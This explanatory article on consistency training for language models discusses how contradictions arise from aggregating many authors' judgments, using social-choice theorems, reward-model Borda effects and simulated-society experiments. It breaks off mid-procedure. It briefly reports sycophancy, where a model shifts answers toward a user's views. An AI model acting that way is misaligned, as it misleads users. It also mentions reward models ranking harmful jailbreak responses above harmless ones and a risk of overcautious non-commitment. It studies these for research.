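# Training language models to resolve contradictions inherited from many human authors

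## The problem and the basic terms

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns this from the writing, worked examples and ratings of a very large number of people, who disagree with one another about facts and values. The trained model's answers read as though one author wrote them, but its answers to related questions can contradict each other. Researchers have built training methods that use the model's own outputs to make these answers agree. These methods are commonly called consistency training, which means any training that rewards a model for outputs that fit together across related inputs or repeated samples, usually without target answers written by humans.

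Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case of a model contradicting itself in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the right answer is no, and the model gave it in 198 of 200 responses. Then they swapped the two names, which made the right answer yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The reasoning it wrote out before answering also changed, from comparing hemispheres to arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

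Each argument looks plausible on its own. A grader with an atlas would mark the second answer wrong, but would not learn that the model had used a different standard for the same two places. Many questions have no such reference to check against. When someone asks for moral advice, a grader can judge whether each reply is reasonable, but two reasonable replies can still contradict each other. Only a procedure that looks at both answers can find the contradiction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that a range of failures goes unnoticed because developers specify and evaluate behaviour one input at a time. Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. Each conversation reads well, so the fault shows only when someone compares the replies given to users with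 opposite opinions.

The fault is not very common on plain factual comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues ran 4,834 pairs of reversed questions through 15 models and counted a pair as a failure only if it met strict criteria for systematic bias. GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget, failed on two pairs.

### Where people's judgments enter

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous collection of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make each next piece of text more probable. This text contains the judgments of millions of authors, mostly without labels to identify whose they are. The model learns to predict both a page that asserts a claim and a page that denies it, and the objective does not reward it for working out which author is right.

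In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations, which are good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to make those responses more probable. Training maximises the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all pairs of a request *x* and a demonstrated response *y*. Each pair adds its own term, so if two writers took opposite positions on similar requests, the sum does not penalise the model for reproducing both.

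The stage after pretraining uses preference ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses or rate a single one, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Pretraining leaves conflicting judgments side by side, but this stage merges them, since reward models learn to predict the majority label and developers filter out or down-weight items on which annotators disagree strongly. Merging can itself create a contradiction, because majority judgments can be inconsistent even when each person's judgments are consistent (the discursive dilemma).

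Developers also train models on principles that people have written, often called a constitution or a model specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes tests of twelve leading models on scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. The paper also reports that the specifications contain principles that directly contradict each other and wording open to several interpretations.

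### Four kinds of contradiction

Two answers contradict each other only relative to a rule, called the consistency relation, that defines which answers are compatible. This rule may require that the two answers be the same, that they be opposite, or that the second follow from the first.

The relation in the river example is a logical one, and Gu and Chen (2026) tested such relations more broadly in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four logical reformulations. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. This second figure depends on accuracy as well as consistency, since a model whose answers were wrong but consistent with each other would also fail. However, wrong base answers can explain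 at most 1.1 percentage points of the failures. In nearly two-fifths of all families, the model answered the base question correctly and then gave an answer incompatible with it. The model was least consistent when "if P then Q" was changed to "if not Q then not P" (72.4%), and almost always consistent when a sentence was changed to the passive voice (98.7%). The reasoning model o4-mini got all five questions right in 96.9% of families.

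A model may also change its answer when only the wording or context of a question changes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that moral judgments were highly sensitive to relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models could not be upheld. Sycophancy is another example, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, even though that opinion should not matter.

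Value judgments on like cases are harder to check, because someone has to decide which cases are alike. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked each of three fairly small open models three variants of a question, keeping the scenario and the ethical school (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics) fixed. Human annotators and Gemini-based agents translated the replies into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. Some of the differences could be justified, because the variants introduced "slightly different moral tensions".

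Finally, a model may state a principle and act against it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a training method of that name, gives the example of a model that complies with a request when its stated rule does not predict compliance. The model could become consistent by refusing such requests or by relaxing the rule, and consistency alone does not determine which is better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that the gap between what models say about themselves and what they do is wide. Models' descriptions of their own tendencies fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour, by 0.02. The descriptions seem to contain general knowledge about AI assistants and little about the particular model.

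### Three sources

Disagreement between authors is the most important source of contradictions for a model trained on the text of many people. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) distinguishes such disagreement from errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention. Annotators who are doing their best may still differ because an item is ambiguous, because they are unsure, because they truly disagree or because several answers are correct. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement followed lasting tendencies of individual annotators and did not look like random noise. A model could in principle learn several such patterns and reproduce different ones depending on the prompt.

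A single author can also be inconsistent. Among the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PRISM, a dataset of preference ratings, 19.91% of the closely similar pairs rated by the same person differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The figure for PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, was 35.66%, but this overstates the problem because four of its seven prompt pairs differed in meaning and deserved different scores. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 16.7% of the comparisons still showed a gap of more than 30 points. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 choices between two responses after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Although that sample is small, it means that training on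 a single careful rater would not remove every contradiction from the data.

Other contradictions are faults of the model and have little to do with disagreements among authors. For example, a model may deny that either of two places at different latitudes is south of the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models tend to answer "no" to a moral dilemma however the question is worded. Cheung told 404 Media that people do not show this bias, and the paper suggests that fine-tuning may introduce it. The bias toward yes or no in factual comparisons seems to begin before fine-tuning. Arcuschin and colleagues measured a higher rate in the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B (3.25%) than in its instruction-tuned counterpart, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (2.09%).

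Gu and Chen give perhaps the clearest evidence that a model's inconsistency need not come from having many human authors. They ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting off and then on high, so the texts and ratings behind the model were the same in both runs. Consistency on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because the model began to reply "cannot be determined" to questions that had definite answers. Consistency on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%.

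Researchers therefore cannot identify the source of a contradiction from a model's output alone. To show that disagreement between authors caused it, they have to control what the authors believed, which so far they have done in simulated societies. Most tests of consistency training use ordinary language models, whose contradictions may come from any of these sources.

### A general training objective

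Pres and colleagues observe that many separate methods can be written as one objective. In its most widely useful form it adds a consistency score to whatever the model was already learning:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n})\big]\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to input *x*. The group *x*<sub>1:n</sub> contains *n* related inputs, and *y*<sub>1:n</sub> contains one sampled answer to each. The consistency function φ takes the whole group and returns 0 if the answers satisfy the consistency relation and −1 if they violate it. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the answers the model would give, and the weight λ sets how much consistency counts. The term ℒ(θ) is the ordinary training term, for example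 the log-probability of known correct answers. Although ℒ is usually called a loss, this formula maximises it; many other papers flip the signs and minimise.

The two questions about the river and the salt flat form a group, where *x*₁ is "Is the river south of the flat?" and *x*₂ is "Is the flat south of the river?" The answers are consistent if exactly one is yes. If we treat Gemini's measured rates as probabilities and, for simplicity, count every response other than no as yes, the model answers no to *x*₁ with probability 0.99 and to *x*₂ with probability 0.63. It gives two noes with probability 0.99 × 0.63 = 0.6237 and two yeses with probability 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037, so the average of φ is −0.6274. The ordinary term is ln 0.99 + ln 0.37, or about −1.00. The table sets λ to 1 and compares this model with two hypothetical ones.

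| Model | Probability of "no" to *x*₁ (correct) | Probability of "yes" to *x*₂ (correct) | Ordinary term | Average of φ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.99 | 0.37 | −1.00 | −0.63 | −1.63 |
| Consistent and right | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Consistent and wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | −9.21 | −0.02 | −9.23 |

Self-consistency is how well a model's answers fit with one another. It doesn't measure whether those answers are true or good, so the right model and the wrong one score the same on it, and only the ordinary term distinguishes them.

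That term also guards against empty solutions. If the relation requires the same answer to every paraphrase, a model can satisfy it by giving one fixed answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in an experiment. Training on the consistency loss alone destroyed the model's ability to tell cases apart, and adding an accuracy loss of equal weight restored it. Pres and colleagues warn of a related outcome in which a model becomes so cautious that it avoids contradicting itself by never committing to anything.

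The score also depends on whether a method compares the model's probabilities or its sampled answers. Many methods compare probabilities. For instance, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) adds to the usual loss a penalty on the distance between the model's output distributions for different formulations of one example. Under such a penalty, a model split evenly between yes and no on both formulations counts as perfectly consistent, although its sampled answers would disagree half the time. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this risk by holding one of the two distributions fixed during each update and also using an ordinary task loss.

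When there is no answer key, as with most value questions, ℒ can instead reward the model for staying close to an earlier version of itself. This prevents collapse but doesn't indicate which answers are correct. If two positions are equally consistent, training would tend to favour the one the model already leaned toward. Whether the model should settle such questions at all is a separate matter.

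### Self-consistency decoding

Consistency training differs from self-consistency decoding, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. In self-consistency decoding, the user samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common. This changes the output but not the model's parameters. Because it compares answers to only one question, it cannot detect a conflict between answers to two different questions. In the river example, a single pair of sampled answers is contradictory about 63% of the time. Voting would make a contradiction more likely, because "no" is the most common answer to both questions and a vote over all 200 responses to each would return the contradictory pair. Pres and colleagues note that other procedures applied at the time of use can reject combinations of answers that violate a relation. These procedures also leave the model unchanged, and the user has to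 run them again for every new group of questions.

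## How consistent authors can add up to an inconsistent model

A model can learn contradictory answers from authors who never contradict themselves. Suppose three people each rank three items in their writing, and a model trained on that writing answers every question the way most of them would. The first author ranks the items a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Two of the three authors rank a above b, two rank b above c, and two rank c above a, so the model gives all three answers even though no single ranking allows them.

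| | Is a above b? | Is b above c? | Is c above a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 (a, b, c) | yes | yes | no |
| Author 2 (b, c, a) | no | yes | yes |
| Author 3 (c, a, b) | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Two of the three authors support each majority answer, but no ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a. Economists and philosophers call this cycle Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French scholar Nicolas de Condorcet. If three authors each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, their majority answers would form a cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of 216 combinations).

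The same thing can happen when one statement follows from others. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They all agree that they should do so exactly when the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. The first employee doubts that the device is effective, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third could not bear the loss. Each condition therefore has a majority of two, yet all three employees vote against the sacrifice because none of them accepts every condition.

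In the discursive dilemma, a group can answer each question as most of its members do and risk contradicting itself, or keep its answers consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

### The List and Pettit theorem

Replacing majority voting with some other rule does not help much, because List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules fails in the same way. They considered rules that take each person's yes-or-no judgments on a set of connected statements and return one set of judgments for the group. The statements include at least P, Q, "P and Q", and "not both P and Q". The rule has to meet three conditions:

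- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap their sets of judgments with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

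A set of judgments is complete if it contains each statement or its negation, and consistent if it never contains both. It is deductively closed if it contains every statement under consideration that follows from its contents. The theorem is that no rule meeting the three conditions always returns a set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The proof for three people uses anonymity and systematicity, which together make the group's judgment on a statement depend only on how many people accept it. Suppose the first person accepts both P and Q, the second only P, and the third only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but the group has not accepted P. List and Pettit extend this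 pattern to larger odd-numbered groups. For even-numbered groups, they construct a tie between "P and Q" and its negation.

Pretraining partly resembles such a rule, because most of the text has no author labels and the objective treats every sentence alike. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all sentences, so what it learns from one statement can change its answer about another, which violates systematicity. List and Pettit also set degrees of confidence aside, whereas a language model produces probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a trained model must contradict itself. However, a model that follows the authors' votes question by question can contradict itself even if each author is consistent. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) tested whether models follow votes in this way by training them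 on the writing of simulated authors.

Groups avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements. They can let one person decide, which breaks anonymity. They can also vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, which breaks systematicity. In the employees' case, this would approve a sacrifice that all three oppose. Voting on the premises also needs agreement on which statements are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about that. Someone who is sure the sacrifice is wrong may reason backwards and conclude that one of the conditions fails. A group can also give up completeness and accept only statements with very broad support, but List and Pettit expect that most groups working this way would get nothing done.

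Many groups settle questions one at a time and let earlier answers constrain later ones. This keeps their answers consistent, but Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that the result can depend on the order of the questions. In their example, most members of a three-member government believe that a country has no weapons of mass destruction, most believe that the government should act against the country if and only if it has such weapons, and most want to act. If the government votes first on the weapons and then on the principle, it concludes that it should not act. If it votes first on acting and then on the principle, it concludes that the country has the weapons, so a decision about what to do settles a question of fact.

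The three rankings behave the same way. If the group first accepts "a above b" and "b above c", it has to place a above c and ends up with the first author's ranking. Starting with "b above c" and "c above a" gives the second author's ranking, and starting with "c above a" and "a above b" gives the third's. A chat model that kept to its earlier answers could be consistent within each conversation and still give different rankings to users who asked the questions in different orders.

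### When majority answers are at risk

Whether majority voting among consistent people can produce a contradiction depends on the size of the minimally inconsistent sets among the statements being voted on. A minimally inconsistent set is a set of statements that cannot all be true but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The statements "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" form such a set with three members. Dietrich and List prove that majority voting always gives consistent results if no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members, and that otherwise some combination of consistent people will produce a contradiction. The only exceptions are groups of two people, which are always safe, and groups of four, which are safe if no minimally inconsistent set has more than three members, because a majority in these groups requires two out of two or three out of four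 votes.

Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and a consistent person cannot accept two contradictory statements, so two such statements cannot both win a majority. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so three statements that cannot all be true can each win a majority even when every person is consistent. A high enough threshold prevents this. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has *z* members, each statement needs the support of more than 1 − 1/*z* of the group. That is more than two thirds for a set of three and more than nine tenths for a set of ten, so long chains of reasoning require near unanimity.

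This helps narrow down where a model's contradictions come from. Gemini's two "no" answers about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro are an incompatible pair, so a majority vote among consistent authors could not have produced them. Such a vote also could not explain why GPT-5.4-mini answered differently when Gu and Chen turned "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P", since the two forms are equivalent. The argument assumes that the same authors answer both questions. On the web, different people may write about a subject in different languages or terms, and then even two majority answers can contradict each other.

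Some known contradictions have the necessary three parts. Betz and Richardson report that the language model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Authors seem unlikely to disagree about this in the required pattern. Their other example more plausibly reflects real disagreement. Delphi, a model built to answer moral questions, labeled it wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat could survive, and wrong to let both die. Three people could together produce these answers if each thought a different option permissible and the other two wrong, since every option would then have two votes for "wrong". The answers are contradictory only if at least one option must be permissible, which some philosophers deny. Betz and Richardson leave open how much of the inconsistency in large language models comes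 from combining judgments.

The kind of disagreement also matters. In *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) simulated groups of fewer than 100 agents who each held consistent views on a set of connected arguments. Majority voting gave inconsistent results mainly in groups with very diverse opinions, and not in highly polarised or moderately diverse ones. This held as long as the evidence left several incompatible views equally justifiable. In the extreme case, where a group splits into two camps that each agree internally, the larger camp wins every vote, so the results match that camp's consistent views.

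List and Pettit describe another safe pattern, in which an odd number of people can be lined up so that, for each statement, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that person's. A corpus with a bitter two-sided dispute may therefore carry less risk of inconsistency than one whose authors differ in many unrelated ways.

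### Vote shares as probabilities

A model that copied the authors' vote shares exactly would give "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" a probability of two thirds each. These probabilities are coherent, even though the three statements cannot all be true. If one of the three authors is drawn at random, the chance that this author accepts a given statement is its vote share. Each author is consistent and so accepts at most two of the three statements. The three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, and here they add up to exactly 2.

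The contradiction appears only when the model chooses each answer separately. If it picks the more probable answer to every question, it always produces the cycle. If it samples the answers independently, it answers yes to all three with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27 and no to all three, a cycle in the other direction, with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, for a total contradiction rate of one in three. Self-consistency decoding would push this rate toward 100%, as in the river example. A model that picked one author at random and gave all of that author's answers would never contradict itself, and over many draws it would still match the vote shares.

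Training against contradictions can therefore change more than the contradictions. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of yes on the three questions, separately sampled answers form a cycle with probability

$$p_1p_2p_3+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3).$$

The chance of a contradiction is zero only if one of the probabilities is 0 and another is 1. A model that answers each question without its other answers in context would therefore have to always give the same answer to at least two questions on which the authors were split two to one.

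Betz and Richardson use a measure that is stricter than probabilistic coherence. They order the probabilities of three jointly inconsistent statements so that *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ *x*₃, and count a violation whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1. The excess is the degree of violation. Three probabilities of two thirds give a violation of one third, even though a group of consistent authors can produce them. In one of their illustrations, the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 add up to 2 and so are coherent, but the violation is 0.2. A violation is therefore a sign that separately chosen answers may clash, but it does not establish that the probabilities are incoherent.

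### Conclusions that nobody writes down

Probabilities can become incoherent without any disagreement at all. Suppose that every author writes "a above b" and "b above c", and that none of them bothers to write "a above c" because readers can work it out. To measure the votes in a case like this, Betz and Richardson define the vote ratio of a statement *s* among *n* authors as

$$\mathrm{VR}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(s),$$

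where *v*<sub>i</sub>(*s*) is 1 if author *i* holds *s* true and can express it, 0 if the author can express its negation, and 0.5 in all other cases. "A above b" and "b above c" each get a vote ratio of 1. Nobody states how a and c compare, so "c above a" gets 0.5. The total is 2.5, which is more than any mixture of consistent authors could produce. A model with these probabilities would be certain of both premises and would guess at the conclusion.

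In half of Betz and Richardson's simulated societies, authors could rank up to 200 items but could write only comparisons between items fewer than 50 places apart. They could express less than half of what they might believe, although a reader could infer the rest. Using a value of 0.5 where authors are silent is a convention, however, and a model that has learned to reason might fill in the missing conclusion correctly.

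A model can repair this kind of inconsistency without overruling any author, by drawing the conclusion they all already accept. With the three-way cycle, any consistent set of answers goes against two of the three authors on at least one question. Training that rewards only consistency gives both repairs the same credit, even if a model shouldn't merge the authors' views at all in the case of the cycle.

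### Preference ratings and the Borda count

The reward models used in RLHF combine people's judgments in another way. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response *a* a score *r*(*a*) and predicts how often raters will prefer it to another response *b*:

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. Since each response to a prompt has one score, the scores cannot form a cycle. If the raters hold the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, every response wins half of its comparisons overall, so the scores are equal. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, although two thirds of the raters prefer a to b.

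The formula does not include the rater's identity. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is not given to the reward model. They prove that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response would win against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, no restrictions on the scores, and a small penalty on large scores so that there is a unique best solution.

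The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Write *p*(*a*, *b*) for the actual share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*. If we ignore the small penalty, setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives, for every response *a*,

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b).$$

The left side is the total share of wins that the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is its actual total. The predicted total rises with *r*(*a*), so a response with more wins overall must get a higher score. The individual predictions can all be wrong as long as the totals match.

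Combining raters' rankings into a single score for each response can overrule a majority. Suppose that three raters rank the responses A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But with two points for each first place and one for each second, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the same rankings also put B first, about 0.31 above A, with A about 1.24 above C.

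| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Share predicted from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts that most raters will prefer B to A, when most of them prefer A. Without C, A would have the higher score. Adding C puts B ahead because all raters prefer B to C, but not all prefer A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, lists this among the known failures that reward models inherit from the Borda rule, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

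The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores would put A first. Developers have no fixed list of responses in which raters compare every pair equally often. The survey cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a short list of separate candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of related outputs and changes while developers collect the ratings. The theorem is best read as an exact account of an idealised case.

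Raters can also exploit the rule. If two of the three people who favour A falsely rank B last, B drops to 5 points and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a well-known property of the Borda count.

A Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for American students applying to college, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2, but four out of five users would prefer a response without it, so the reward model would score a response that includes it lower. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking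 does match the ranking by average value, under mild conditions, when hidden context adds only random noise with the same distribution for every response. Random lapses by raters could fit that description, but stable differences between groups of people often would not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of merging two standards. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters judged which of two responses was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half of the data and a third on both, then had them score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful output. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The figure fell to 13.4% for a version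 of the combined model that estimated a range of scores for each response, when responses were judged by the low end of that range. The range retains some of the disagreement that a single score discards, but when the low end wasn't used, the same version did worse than the ordinary combined model, at 32.1%.

Even a transitive score guarantees a consistent order only among responses to the same prompt. "Is a above b?", "Is b above c?" and "Is c above a?" are three prompts with two possible answers each, and with two options the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. If the three authors in the original example rated these answers, the reward model would score yes above no every time. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model from the authors' two-to-one split toward a firm yes on all three, turning coherent probabilities into contradictory answers.

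## Experiments with simulated societies of authors

In their 2022 study, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of authors so that they could control what the authors believed. Each author held consistent views. They trained a separate language model on each society's writing and compared the model's answers with the authors' votes. They then trained each model on text it had written itself, and its contradictions became much rarer. They present both this remedy and their explanation, that models inherit contradictions from many authors, as new.

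### The societies and their language

The simulated authors write in an artificial language with 200 names, *a*₁ to *a*₂₀₀, and two relations, R and S. Betz and Richardson suggest thinking of the names as tennis players, R as "is taller than" and S as "is shorter than". Every sentence compares two players. The comparisons are transitive, and "*x* is taller than *y*" means the same as "*y* is shorter than *x*". This is just enough logic for the three-way cycles that make majority voting fail.

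Each author ranks some or all of the players. In one of the paper's illustrations, an author ranks nine players from tallest to shortest as 2, 4, 10, 1, 7, 8, 9, 6, 5 and has no view about player 3. Her texts are arguments made up only of sentences she believes. For example, she might write that 2 is taller than 1 and that 9 is shorter than 1, and conclude that 2 is taller than 9. A model that learns to imitate such texts also learns to write deductions, which the remedy depends on.

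The societies had 5, 15 or 25 members. The share of players whose order the members agreed on in advance was zero, a quarter, half or three quarters. In half the societies, authors could express everything they believed, and in the other half they had the 50-place limit described earlier. There were five societies for each of the 24 combinations. Each society produced 101,000 texts, with an equal share from each author.

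Betz and Richardson also used Kendall's tau to divide the societies into a more diverse half and a less diverse half. Tau is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for two unrelated ones. The values ran from −0.03 to 0.22, which is lower than the design suggests. Two authors who rank all 200 players and share the order of 150 agree on at least 56% of pairs. If they agreed on the other pairs only by chance, tau would be about 0.56. The division may therefore be rougher than it looks.

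The models used the architecture of T5, a text-to-text model from Google, but started from random parameters, so each model learned only from the texts of one society. Half of the training examples had gaps for the model to fill, and the other half gave the opening of a text for it to complete.

### Measuring beliefs and contradictions

To find out what a model "believes" about players 2 and 1, Betz and Richardson gave it the sentence "*a*₂ R *a*₁" with the R hidden. They treated the probability that the model assigned to R in the gap as its degree of belief that player 2 is taller. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that a model that has only been pretrained might have no beliefs, because its internal states serve to predict text and do not aim at truth. The experiments do not depend on whether the model has beliefs, since they compare one set of numbers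 with another.

Suppose that a model gives these degrees of belief:

- "*a* is taller than *b*": 0.9
- "*b* is taller than *c*": 0.9
- "*a* is shorter than *c*": 0.8

The three statements cannot all be true. The model violates the transitivity constraint if its two lowest values add up to more than 1, and here they exceed it by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. If its belief in the third statement fell to 0.1, the violation would disappear.

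The constraint comes from fuzzy logic, which allows values between true and false. The statements *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, ordered from least to most believed, have values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. One common rule gives "both *s*₂ and *s*₃" the lower of their values, *x*₂. If both are true, then *s*₁ is false, and "*s*₁ is false" has the value 1 − *x*₁. A conclusion should be at least as credible as its premises, so 1 − *x*₁ must be at least *x*₂. Betz and Richardson report how often a model violates the constraint and by how much on average.

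A model whose degrees of belief were independent random numbers between 0 and 1 would violate the constraint a quarter of the time. If each belief were instead a firm yes or no decided by a coin toss, the rate would be an eighth. A model that gave every statement exactly 0.5 would never violate the constraint, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also gives some statements degrees of belief well away from 0.5.

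### How closely the models followed the votes

The models matched the vote ratio well when most authors expressed a view on a statement, and poorly otherwise. The table gives the mean squared difference between the two, grouped by the share of authors who held a view on the statement and could express it.

| Reach | Authors | No authors | Up to a third | One to two thirds | More than two thirds |
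|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5 | 0.179 | 0.106 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| Unlimited | 15 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Unlimited | 25 | – | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| Under 50 places | 5 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| Under 50 places | 15 | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| Under 50 places | 25 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

The square roots of the values in the last column give a typical difference of 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was closest when authors had limited reach. These authors had fewer different things to say, so each statement that nearly everyone could express appeared about twice as often in a corpus of the same size.

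The value of 0.197 in the "No authors" column means that the model was typically close to certain about comparisons that no author had written down. The vote ratio of such a statement is 0.5 by convention, so the largest possible squared difference is 0.25, and a value of 0.197 puts the model's degrees of belief typically about 0.44 away from 0.5. When reach is limited, this need not be a mistake, because the model may have inferred the unstated comparisons. With unlimited reach, a comparison is missing only if no author ranked both players, so the model's confidence has much weaker support. The figures do not show how much of this confidence comes from sound inference.

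Some models violated up to one in five transitivity constraints, not far from the rate for random beliefs. Models tended to violate more constraints when their society's vote ratios also violated more (correlation 0.54). Betz and Richardson conclude "for lack of an alternative explanation" that the models were inconsistent because they combined judgments sentence by sentence.

The correlation of 0.54 supports that conclusion but leaves room for other causes, because inconsistency in the votes accounts for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation between models. Betz and Richardson note that diverse texts make it harder for a model to memorise facts consistently, so diversity could raise both rates, and aggregation may not fully explain the correlation. The smallest societies had five authors. A society with a single author would have been a useful control, because it would show how often a model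 contradicts itself when nobody disagrees.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a model can acquire contradictions from authors who don't contradict themselves. Betz and Richardson knew every author's beliefs, every author was consistent, and the models' beliefs stayed close to the votes wherever most authors had expressed a view.

### Training on self-written text

The remedy is a loop of 600 steps, and Betz and Richardson ran it four times for each of the 120 models. One step works as follows:

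1. The procedure picks 200 prompts made of sentences that the model believes strongly.
2. The model continues each prompt in five ways, and each continuation receives a score that reflects how probable it is as a text.
3. The procedure cuts the texts into sentences and discards any that break the grammar. It keeps sentences only from texts that have at least six well-formed ones and a score in the top 15%.
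4. It hides the R or S in each remaining sentence.
5. The model trains once on filling these gaps, and the next step begins with the updated model.

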